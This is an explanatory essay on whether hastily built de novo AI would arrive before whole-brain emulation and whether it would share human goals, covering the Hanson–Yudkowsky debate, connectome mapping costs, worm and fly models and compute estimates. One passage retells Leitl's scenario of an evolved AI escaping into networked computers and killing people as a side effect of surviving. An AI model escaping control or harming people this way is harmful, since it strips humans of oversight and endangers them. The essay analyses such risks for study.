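# Quick-and-dirty AI before whole-brain emulation: which comes first, and would it be friendly?

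## Two routes to a machine mind and two claims about them

Whole-brain emulation and de novo artificial intelligence are two proposed ways of making a machine that can do the intellectual work of a person. Emulation, which many writers call uploading, would copy a particular person's brain into software. In de novo AI, programmers would build an intelligent system by whatever method works, without copying a brain. From the 1990s, a small circle of writers argued about which would arrive first. Many of them came to expect de novo AI, and to worry about it. A copy of a person would presumably start out with that person's goals, whereas an engineered system might have almost any goals. This raises the question of whether the easiest AI to build would share human goals if it arrived before emulation.

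The people involved were few and mostly knew one another. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term Friendly AI, were both arguing on the Extropians email list in September 1998, and *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes messages from each. They later shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they debated how abruptly machine intelligence would take off. Yudkowsky then started LessWrong, a discussion site. He worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as did Anna Salamon and, as a visiting fellow, Carl Shulman. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson described the institute a little drily as devoted to the belief that one powerful mind will soon rule the world. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Some of the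 agreement among these writers comes from their having read each other for years.

### Porting a mind and writing one

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares AI and uploading to two ways of getting a useful program from an old computer onto a new one. A firm can write a new program that does the same job, which requires its programmers to understand the job. Or it can port the old code, which requires them to understand only the language of the code, not why the program works. Hanson described an upload as a port and AI as the rewrite, the problem of "designing intelligent systems from scratch".

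In his port, neuroscientists first learn to recognise the small units of a brain, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. For each kind of unit, they find a model good enough to predict how its state changes as signals reach it. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the whole responds to inputs much as the original brain would have, even if nobody knows how a brain produces a thought.

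Hanson's later *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* restates the point. To build ordinary AI, people must understand the entire brain, or at least most of what is useful in it, well enough to build a working replacement. Emulation requires that level of understanding only for brain cells, which take in signals, change their state and send signals out. This does not settle which route is easier, because emulation also requires reading billions of cells out of an actual brain, while AI designers are free to do the brain's work in a very different way.

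Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the idea a definition: scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They also separated emulation from simulation, and the separation matters for everything that follows. Write the brain's state at time t as x(t). Inputs I and a rule f carry it to the next state, and a function g turns the state into outputs O:

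x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Now take a second system with its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A chatbot that had learned to write letters in a dead novelist's style would at best simulate her, because even if the letters convinced her sister, a different process would have produced them.

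No model of a brain could pass even the simulation test if the test were applied strictly. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics (three neurons can be enough to produce them), so a tiny error at the start grows until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of a woman that met this standard would not predict what she will say next Tuesday, but it would say something she might equally well have said.

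None of this requires the copy to have an inner life. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) set mental states aside and defined emulations by what they reliably do. That definition is enough for asking how a machine will act. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described emulation as "copying specific individuals", including their behaviour, goals and voice. Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer whose upload would know contract law from its first minute, as would a copy of the upload.

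Large language models, which people now use every day, are a form of de novo AI. Engineers train them on text rather than copying anyone's brain, and their "neurons" are simple arithmetic units loosely inspired by biology.

### A word that changed its meaning

Brain-like AI, also called neuromorphic AI, falls between the two. It borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any particular person. For example, if neuroscientists worked out the rule by which the cortex learns, engineers could put that rule into a machine of their own design. The machine need not resemble a human in any other way, so the shared mechanism is poor evidence that it would share human values. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns that an AI which takes only a few key insights from brains might be very unlike humans.

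Older texts use "neuromorphic" differently, and a reader who misses this can mistake an author's view for its opposite. Around 2008 the Singularity Institute built The Uncertain Future, a web tool that turned visitors' guesses about technology into a forecast. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines "neuromorphic AI" as a software model of the human brain, detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence, whose programmers copy features they need not understand. This is essentially Hanson's port, except that the model need not copy a particular person. The Institute called all other AI "non-neuromorphic".

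A few years later, "neuromorphic" was the name of a rival to emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that work on brain emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it succeeded, which makes no sense under the older usage. In 2017 Daniel Eth, of Yale's applied physics department, used the three-way division that has since become usual: de novo AI built from the ground up, neuromorphic AI based loosely on the principles of the brain, and emulation of a particular brain. The newer usage is better for this debate because it distinguishes neuromorphic AI from emulations, and the two may have completely different goals.

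Human-level AI can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. The Uncertain Future specifies that such an AI may lack consciousness, a sense of humour, social common sense and the ability to love, as long as it solves problems and achieves goals about as competently as a human. The definition doesn't require the AI's goals to be good.

An AI is "Friendly", with a capital F, if its goals are good for humanity and stay so as the AI changes. An AI that set out to cure malaria would be Friendly if it refused cures that its makers would find monstrous, and still refused them after rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced a book-length treatment of the subject that he had begun eight months earlier as a "small subpaper". The abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* explains "Friendly" as "benevolent". Most researchers now speak of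 alignment instead, meaning that an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value, which is slightly different because people can intend harm.

### The AI that is easiest to build

"Quick-and-dirty AI" is an informal description of the human-level AI that takes the least work to make, which its builders get running soon and without any theory that secures its values. The most exact statement of the idea is in a comment Shulman wrote on LessWrong in 2010. He reported that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute thought it would probably be better for emulation to come before de novo AI, though he added that this judgement might not survive further analysis. To explain why, he contrasted a singleton of emulations with an AI design "optimized for ease of development rather than safety".

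Shulman's comparison is uneven. He compared emulations that had already formed a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker able to solve the world's largest coordination problems, with an AI whose makers had cut corners. He did not compare two careful projects or two hasty ones. One could defend this pairing by arguing that AI invites haste more than emulation does, and Shulman did argue along those lines. But that is a further premise, and a reader who rejects it can accept the contrast and still have no preference between emulation and AI as such.

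Eugene Leitl gave an early picture of the easy kind in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (2001), a message to the Extropians list. He later took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's report. Leitl imagined a world full of fast, networked computers running clumsy human-made code. Somebody finds a Darwinian method that uses this hardware far better and breeds the core of an AI with it. The AI gets loose in the network, deliberately or by accident, and people soon lose control. They may then die as "a simple side effect" of what the new software does to survive.

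Leitl's program doesn't fit neatly into either of The Uncertain Future's categories. It doesn't copy a brain, but it also lacks the "theory of intelligence as its guiding force" that the tool's makers said non-neuromorphic AI would have. Leitl's breeder has only a procedure that produces something clever. The quick-and-dirty label refers to this kind of AI, whose builders can explain how they made it but not why it wants what it wants.

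### Order and values

Leitl's message combines two claims that many later writers also held together. The order claim is that the easiest human-level AI will exist before the first emulation of a human being. The values claim is that such an AI would not be friendly unless somebody deliberately made it so.

The order claim is about human-level systems, so a chess program that beat everyone decades ago doesn't support it. The claim would still be true if brain-like AI came first with the help of neuroscience that researchers gathered for emulation, even though emulation research would then have sped up AI's arrival.

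Quick-and-dirty AI is by definition AI without a theory that secures its values, but it could still have good values. Its makers might be lucky, or training might produce good values for reasons nobody had worked out. The values claim is that this will not happen, or at least that nobody should count on it, so the claim is not true by definition. "Not friendly" also does not mean hostile. Yudkowsky's abstract pairs "safe" with "uncaring", and Leitl's story involves no hatred.

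Either claim can be true while the other is false:

| | AI built for ease would not be friendly | AI built for ease would be friendly anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **It arrives before emulation** | Both claims true. This is the early writers' fear, and Leitl's story is an instance of it. | Only the order claim true. Emulation loses the race, and for safety it hardly matters. |
| **Emulation arrives before it** | Only the values claim true. The danger comes later, and emulated people are there to meet it. | Neither claim true. The worry that remains is how the emulations themselves behave. |

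Hanson's 1994 essay belongs in the lower row because he assumed that AI would prove hard and worked out how uploads would then affect wages and population. The lower left cell is less reassuring than it looks because, as Salamon pointed out, if human researchers can design an AI, emulated ones can design it faster, so emulation might delay the problem only briefly in calendar time.

The table does not address whether it would be good for emulation to come first. Someone could accept both claims and still dread a world of copied people. A forum comment, *I think you're overly confident that WBE would be irrelevant*, separates this normative question from the forecast, for which it lists three options: emulation-first is likely anyway, possible with advocacy and funding, or very unlikely even then. The commenter picks the last option and therefore spends little thought on whether emulation-first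 would be good. That is sensible if the forecast is right, and it shows how much can depend on the claim about order, which is not a claim about values.

The Uncertain Future's makers recommended estimating a forecast in pieces so that two people who differ about the whole can find the piece they differ about. They also admitted that their tool treated the pieces as independent when they were not, and the same problem arises with the two claims here. The early writers' fear needs both claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the less probable of them, but one cannot simply multiply two separate guesses. Someone who gives the order claim 90 per cent, and thinks the values claim 50 per cent likely in worlds where AI does come first, should give the fear 45 per cent. The 50 per cent has to be a judgement about those worlds in particular, because an AI that beats emulation by being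 very easy to make may have been made with less care than one that took a century, and may also be a different kind of machine.

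## What a brain emulation needs and how much of it exists

Whether AI arrives before emulation depends partly on how much of an emulation anyone can build today. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom split the work into three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model. They mostly had in mind a destructive scan, in which a laboratory would chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them. Software would then trace each cell from slice to slice.

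They also ranked the possible results. A "functional" emulation shows some of the basic activity of a brain, such as the slow waves of sleep. A "species generic" emulation behaves and learns like a human, but not like any particular person. An "individual" emulation, or upload, resembles one particular brain more than any other.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), published seventeen years later, gives a different list of three capabilities: recording the activity of living brains, mapping the structure of dead ones, and building working models from both kinds of data. It lists recording separately because a picture of a neuron may not be enough to tell how the neuron behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom had counted this among their main uncertainties, and most of the field's present difficulties come from it.

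### How much detail a copy needs

Nobody knows how small the parts of the model have to be. An emulator of an old games console copies the console's bits and ignores the currents in its wires, because the currents affect the game only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and emulation works only if brains have it at some scale larger than the atom. Turbulent water lacks it, because predicting the large eddies requires tracking the small ones as well. If brains are like that, their roadmap concludes that emulation is infeasible.

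John Fiala, who attended the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, proposed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum mechanics. In an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. A level 4 model tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each synapse. Level 5 adds ion channels, the pores through which currents cross a cell's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states of protein complexes. By the roadmap's figures, level 8 takes a billion times as much computing as level 4.

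Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question central and unresolved. Factors they think might matter include gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), glial cells, particular proteins, and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). They propose collecting every kind of data from the same individual animals, using worms, young fish and flies, to see which kinds a faithful model needs.

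### Scanning

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less. The workshop participants thought that following them would require a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometres within each slice, with slices 50 nanometres thick. Electron microscopes can resolve detail this fine, and nearly all existing connectomes come from them. The difficulty is the amount of data, since images of one human brain at 10 nanometres in every direction, which produces a similar amount, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

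Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Researchers have made about ten maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They have also finished maps of one adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and of one adult male's brain and nerve cord, which together have about 166,000 neurons. Finishing a map includes proofreading, in which people check the software's tracing, rejoin neurons it has broken into fragments and split apart neurons it has wrongly fused. The female fly's brain took 33 person-years of proofreading.

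The largest dense map from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. This cube contains about 120,000 neurons, almost as many as a whole fly brain, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. The cube is about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The project also recorded cell activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the cube more useful to modellers than its size suggests. A human sample of about the same volume is 0.00007 per cent of a brain. People have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

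Electron micrographs are also greyscale, and they show where a synapse is but very little about which transmitter crosses it or which receptors and ion channels the two cells carry. A synapse's effect depends on these. Expansion microscopy may help. Laboratories soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as twenty times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve synapses, and fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, has used such labels to give neurons different combinations of colours, which helps software tell them apart.

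### What a map of a whole brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what it would take to map the whole mouse brain. Schons reports its figures in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Imaging 70 million neurons would cost $200 to 300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading, in which people check a computer's work, would cost another $7 to 21 billion, because a mouse neuron branches so widely that checking one can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. The proofreading estimate may be too low, since it works out at $100 to 300 per neuron and Schons puts the current price in rodents at about $1,000.

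A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,230 times as many as a mouse. The simplest way to scale the mouse estimate to a human brain is to multiply everything by 1,230. The last row of the table assumes that software cuts the human labour of proofreading by a factor of 80.

| | Mouse | Human (mouse × 1,230) |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $250–370 billion |
| Proofreading by people | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |
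| Proofreading, labour cut 80-fold | $90–260 million | $110–320 billion |

The factor of 80 is Schons's figure for PATHFINDER, a tool that Google Research released in 2025. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes to join two fragments, the network scores the result on whether it branches and curves like a real neuron, and the tool rejects implausible joins before a person sees them.

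For the mouse, this removes the main obstacle, since proofreading then costs about as much as imaging. For a human brain, the total is still enormous but no longer impossible, and microscopes cost at least as much as people. The imaging row is probably too low as well, because imaging costs depend more on the volume of tissue than on the number of cells, and human neurons are further apart. A cubic millimetre is 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain and 0.00007 per cent of a human one, a ratio of nearly 3,000. At that ratio, imaging a human brain with Wellcome's methods would cost $570 to 860 billion.

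Schons, who led the 2025 report and argues for more investment in the field, hopes for much lower prices. He thinks expansion microscopy, coloured labels and PATHFINDER together could lead to a mouse map for $100 million, and that a first human map might cost about $100 billion. His human figure assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading, which nobody has yet shown on a whole mammalian brain. But costs have already fallen, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals.

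### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They listed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. According to Schons, a single computer chip of the 1980s could have run 2,000 simple model neurons. Nobody has yet built a model that does everything the worm does, even though the wiring map and a chip that could run that many simple model neurons have existed for forty years.

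The map omits most of what a modeller needs. It can show that neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, but to predict what B does when A is active, a modeller must also know whether the synapse excites or inhibits B, how strongly and quickly it acts, how B's membrane responds, and whether any of this changes with use. The worm's learning depends on such changes. It comes to prefer smells it has encountered with food, which a fixed wiring diagram cannot explain.

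Signals also travel by routes that the map doesn't show. Randi and colleagues (2023, described in Zanichelli et al.) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signal flow often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Among these chemicals are the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides, which no simulation of the worm includes.

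The gaps are hard to fill by watching a living worm and adjusting the model until it matches. The best recordings capture only about half of the neurons, for minutes at a time, and they leave causes ambiguous. If neuron B falls silent whenever neuron A fires, A may be inhibiting B directly, A may be exciting a third neuron that inhibits B, or an unseen neuron may be affecting both. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to switch A on and off. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

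The worm models built so far show the effects of these gaps. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, builds its worm from ion channels. Laboratories had measured only a small subset of the channels, so the modellers inferred the others from related channels in other organisms. Their worm can crawl, but it doesn't follow smells, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. Its neurons send signals to its body but receive none back.

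BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed that loop by joining 136 detailed neurons to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated environment. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does, but it leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and all its other behaviours. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, then used an optimiser to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of a living worm. An optimiser can produce the right activity with the wrong synapses, so nobody can say how far BAAIWorm emulates the worm, rather than only simulating one, until somebody tests the synapses themselves.

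On the companion website to State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025), project leader Schons summarises a common complaint from sceptics as "Still no convincing digital worm." In his essay, he answers that worms are difficult to study for reasons that have little to do with the size of their brains. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second and twists its body into shapes that no current algorithm can track, so recording from it is in some ways harder than recording from a larger animal that keeps still.

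This is a reasonable explanation of why the map led to so little, but nobody can record every neuron in a human brain either. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. They therefore want to study small animals, in which scientists can measure everything, to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. Modellers could then apply the results to mammals. Human emulation seems to depend on this inference, which as of 2025 nobody could make reliably in any animal.

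### Flies, fish and mice

The fruit fly gives more encouragement. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of nearly the whole adult brain, with more than 127,400 neurons, from the finished female map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage that leaks away over time, and it fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

w(i,j) = s(i) × n(i,j) × W

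where n(i,j) is the number of synapses that the map shows from i to j, and s(i) is +1 or −1 depending on whether neuron i's predicted transmitter excites or inhibits. W is a single number, the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum.

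The team then activated other taste neurons in the model, and neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and compared the results with real flies. They checked which neurons respond, which are needed for feeding or grooming, and which can trigger either behaviour on their own. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that gives this figure, so it is not an outside assessment. The result is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that the wiring, plus a guess at which synapses inhibit, determines most of what some circuits do.

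These circuits are short, however, running from a sense organ to a muscle, and biologists already understood them well. The model's neurons stay silent until they receive input, whereas many real ones fire spontaneously. The model has no gap junctions, no body and no learning. Its dopamine only excites neurons, although in a real brain dopamine also modulates how other neurons behave. Real flies court with songs and remember rejection, but nothing in the results suggests that the model could do either.

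Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the missing numbers by training a network. They took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, extended it to about 45,000 neurons, and left the synapse strengths and cell response times to be learned. Then they trained the network to detect movement in clips from a film. The trained cells had properties that biologists had already measured in real flies, such as a preference for movement in a particular direction, and the results depended heavily on correct wiring. So a map and a known task can together reveal a good deal about function. But the method needs a task to train on, and it is hard to see what that would be for most of a human brain.

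Films of simulated flies walking and flying are easy to misread because they don't show whether a copy of a fly's brain controls the body. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) made a simulated fly with 67 body segments that makes rapid turns in the air and finds its way along winding trenches. It is controlled by an artificial neural network trained by trial and error and by imitating the paths of real flies. NeuroMechFly, another simulated body, does use part of a connectome, in a task where Lappalainen's visual model helps it follow another fly. But neither body is controlled by a copy of a fly's brain.

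Larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test than worms or flies. A team from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish over roughly two hours, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the fish's connectome in 2026. With wiring and activity from the same individual, modellers could directly check how well the wiring predicts the activity.

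Researchers have modelled only parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with roughly €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data but fell short of several of its original aims.

### Running a human-sized model

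Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power that a human emulation would need at each level by multiplying the number of parts by the work per part and the number of time steps per second. They then projected when a million dollars would buy that much. One set of dates assumes that prices keep falling at the faster rate seen for supercomputers, and the other assumes the slower rate seen for commodity computers.

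| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year at $1 million, fast trend | Year at $1 million, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Firing of single neurons | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Ion channels and currents | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
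| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, summarised Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates as 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second, available for a million dollars between about 2019 and 2044. The computing range covers levels 4 to 6, but the dates come only from the fast trend. On the slow trend, the same machines would cost a million dollars between 2042 and 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers debatable, and the level 4 figure of 10^18 doesn't match their assumptions. They assumed 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per synapse and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19.

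Schons also estimates about 10^19 for a human model made of simple neurons. He thinks it would take some 20,000 of the graphics processors that AI companies use, which is roughly what a large data centre holds. Each would have to cost at most $50 for a million dollars to buy that many. Even if the roadmap's lower figure is right and a tenth as many are enough, each would have to cost at most $500. The fast trend's date for level 4 has therefore passed without the million-dollar machine, though a company that can fill a data centre already has a computer of about the right size.

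The deeper levels remain far beyond current hardware. At the same speed per chip, a level 5 model would need about 20 million processors and a level 6 model about 20 billion. Estimates for the simplest models are also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. If human neurons needed no more than that, 86 billion of them would need at most about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, about a thirtieth of Schons's figure.

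The main difficulty with the hardware is now moving data rather than raw speed. Model neurons have to exchange signals constantly, and the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and guessed the wiring from one author's brain scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation showed that a computer can hold a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but it did not reproduce the wiring of any real person's brain.

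In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to limit large simulations. By 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues considered the shortage of biological data a more fundamental constraint. Forecasts based on the price of computers are therefore less useful, because cheaper computers don't supply missing data such as the strength of synapses.

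Because nobody can measure everything in one brain, Schons expects modellers to combine data from many, and the first human emulation to lack the memories and personality of any particular person. It would be "species generic" in the roadmap's terms, not an upload. The usual reason for trusting an emulation is that it would start with a known person's goals, which a composite of many brains would not have.

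## Why AI was expected before brain emulation

Most writers who expected AI to come before emulation formed that view before anyone had mapped a fly's brain, so the shortage of biological data played little part in their reasoning. They compared the two tasks instead. Emulation works only if every stage of the copying works, while AI needs only one workable design. Engineers have seldom reproduced an animal's abilities by copying the animal in detail. A designer starting from scratch can also keep what is useful in human thinking and drop the rest.

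### Every step, or any design

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, gave the usual list of what emulation requires: computing power, scanning and models of brain cells. Emulation is impossible if any of the three is missing, whereas AI researchers need only one design to work, even if nearly everything else they try fails.

An example with arbitrary numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose each of the three steps to emulation has an independent 50 per cent chance of being ready by a certain date. The chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Suppose also that AI researchers have three designs, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working by then. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 49 per cent. If the two routes are also independent of each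 other, there is a 43 per cent chance that only AI exists by that date and a 6 per cent chance that only emulation does.

That result depends heavily on the emulation steps and the AI designs succeeding or failing independently. If there is an even chance that one thing, such as funding for neuroscience, makes all three emulation steps succeed or fail together, emulation's chance rises to 31 per cent. Now suppose every AI design needs the same missing discovery, which has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in time, and each design has an even chance of working if it does. Each design still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 35 per cent.

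| Assumption | Emulation by the date | AI by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Steps independent, designs independent | 12.5% | 49% |
| Steps partly linked, designs share one obstacle | 31% | 35% |
| Steps succeed or fail together, and so do designs | 50% | 20% |

In the last row emulation is the better bet, although no single step or design has become any easier or harder.

The steps to brain emulation are probably linked, as are the routes to AI. Scanning and cell modelling draw on the same laboratories and grants. Both main disputants thought the routes to AI shared an obstacle. Yudkowsky thought researchers did not yet understand intelligence, and Hanson thought their systems knew too little. The number of steps and routes also depends on how one divides them. Each step in emulation has alternatives, such as scanning with electron microscopes or expansion microscopy, and an AI design has parts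 that must all work together. The argument is a reason to lean towards AI coming first, but it doesn't show how far to lean.

The need to finish every step also creates a financial problem, which is harder to dispute. In a post from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagined how investors would approach emulation. In his account, an emulation has little direct value if running it costs more than any human wage. He guessed that dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and that most would close within a decade because few investors tolerate ten years of losses. A partly finished emulation of a lawyer would be worth nothing to a client, but AI developers can sell a program that does a small part of a lawyer's work straight away.

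### Aeroplanes and birds

In November 2007 Yudkowsky challenged Hanson to find a precedent for emulation, meaning any case in the history of technology where someone first obtained a useful effect by copying biology at a low level, without understanding how the effect arises. Cars do not copy the biochemistry of horses, sonar does not copy the biochemistry of bats, and nobody builds dams the way beavers do. Yudkowsky concluded that engineers eventually understand and reproduce even very mysterious natural phenomena, and that by the time they can do so, they work backwards from the result they want.

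This argument does not imply a date for AI. Nobody in 1880 could have known when a powered aircraft would fly, but a sensible person might have guessed that the first one would not copy a bird's muscles and tendons. Aircraft designers used wings for lift but left out the feathers. Similarly, a designer of minds could leave out fatigue, boredom and unreliable memory. Tyler went further in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, calling the human brain an extremely poor component that engineers would probably replace early.

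Hanson conceded that he knew of no important biological precedent for copying a system without understanding it, and that this should give people pause. But he pointed out that people do copy other complex systems this way when they want to reproduce how the system responds to its inputs. They port software and record music, engineers copy devices they only partly understand, and organisations copy one another's procedures. He argued that nobody had yet wanted to reproduce the responses of complex biological software, so Yudkowsky's examples of horses and beavers did not really test the approach.

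Whether the bird comparison applies therefore depends on what the customer wants. An airline needs lift and doesn't need its planes to resemble birds in other ways. Someone who wants a butler needs a machine that knows what people mean by "the good glasses", and that knowledge is in any butler's brain but not in a theory of intelligence. Someone who wants a cure for malaria may not care whether the machine thinks like a person. Both kinds of customer exist, so neither analogy covers every case.

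Hanson's examples also vary in value. A recording repeats a single performance and cannot respond to new inputs. A ported program can, but the programmers who port it have all of its code and a manual for the language, while researchers trying to emulate a brain have neither.

People still disagreed in 2011 about which would come first. In the comments on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong post, Tyler called the idea that emulations would come first pretty crazy. Another commenter replied that emulation was like the moon landing as it looked in about 1962, a matter of scaling up known methods, though it would take much longer than a decade. That comparison makes emulation look easier than it is, because engineers in 1962 knew the laws that govern a rocket's path, whereas nobody has equally reliable rules for how a neuron behaves.

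### A date from 1999 and a basement in 2002

In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) defended a forecast that uploading would arrive in about 2040. His opponent on the Extropians list, who posted as den Otter, preferred uploading to AI and said Yudkowsky expected AI around 2020. Yudkowsky had credited the uploading date to *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, an article by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, but den Otter had checked the article and could not find the date. Merkle had concluded only that people could determine the structure of a human brain with about a billion dollars, specially designed hardware and the conventional technology of the next ten to twenty years.

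Yudkowsky agreed with den Otter. On a second look, he saw that Merkle was proposing a detailed wiring diagram, made from brain slices over three years. He doubted that this would preserve even the brain's ability to compute, and thought it would mostly be a useful hint for AI researchers. He still seemed to remember an estimate of 2040 for real uploading but could not say whose, so its origin is unknown and it should not be credited to Merkle. His doubt about wiring diagrams has held up better than the 2040 forecast.

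The twenty-year gap between AI and uploading also depended on an assumption about nanotechnology, which here meant machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky thought uploading would follow about four years after nanotechnology was invented. According to den Otter, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in around 2015, which would put uploading in about 2019, no later than AI. He did not rely on this because he expected the American government to seize the technology, leading to a dictatorship or a war.

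He also noted that someone could at least try to run an AI secretly on a network of home computers, whereas uploading without nanotechnology needs a huge laboratory, which nobody can hide.

Three years later, in a reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky used this to argue that AI would come first. Leitl had proposed that a small group of uploads refrain from improving themselves, scan a few million people, and spread the stored copies across the solar system before anybody built an AI. Yudkowsky asked how a world could have enough computing power to upload millions of people while nobody had made an AI from the computers "just lying around in the basement". He thought uploading was such an improbable alternative that he would have called the comparison a straw man if Leitl had not been seriously proposing it.

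This is a strong reply to Leitl's plan, which requires a long period with vast amounts of computing and no AI. It is weaker against a single early emulation, which might need most of the world's best hardware and leave little in anyone's basement. It also assumes that AI researchers mainly lack computing power. If they instead lack knowledge of what to program, they can have enough computing power for decades without building an AI.

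### Hanson's case for the other order

Hanson's argument for emulation starts from the possibility that designing an intelligence is among the hardest design tasks people face. In his 1994 essay, he observed that the brain is one of the most complex systems known, and argued that computers might match its power well before anyone could write software to match its abilities. Software lags behind hardware, and he noted that programmers of the 1990s could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could.

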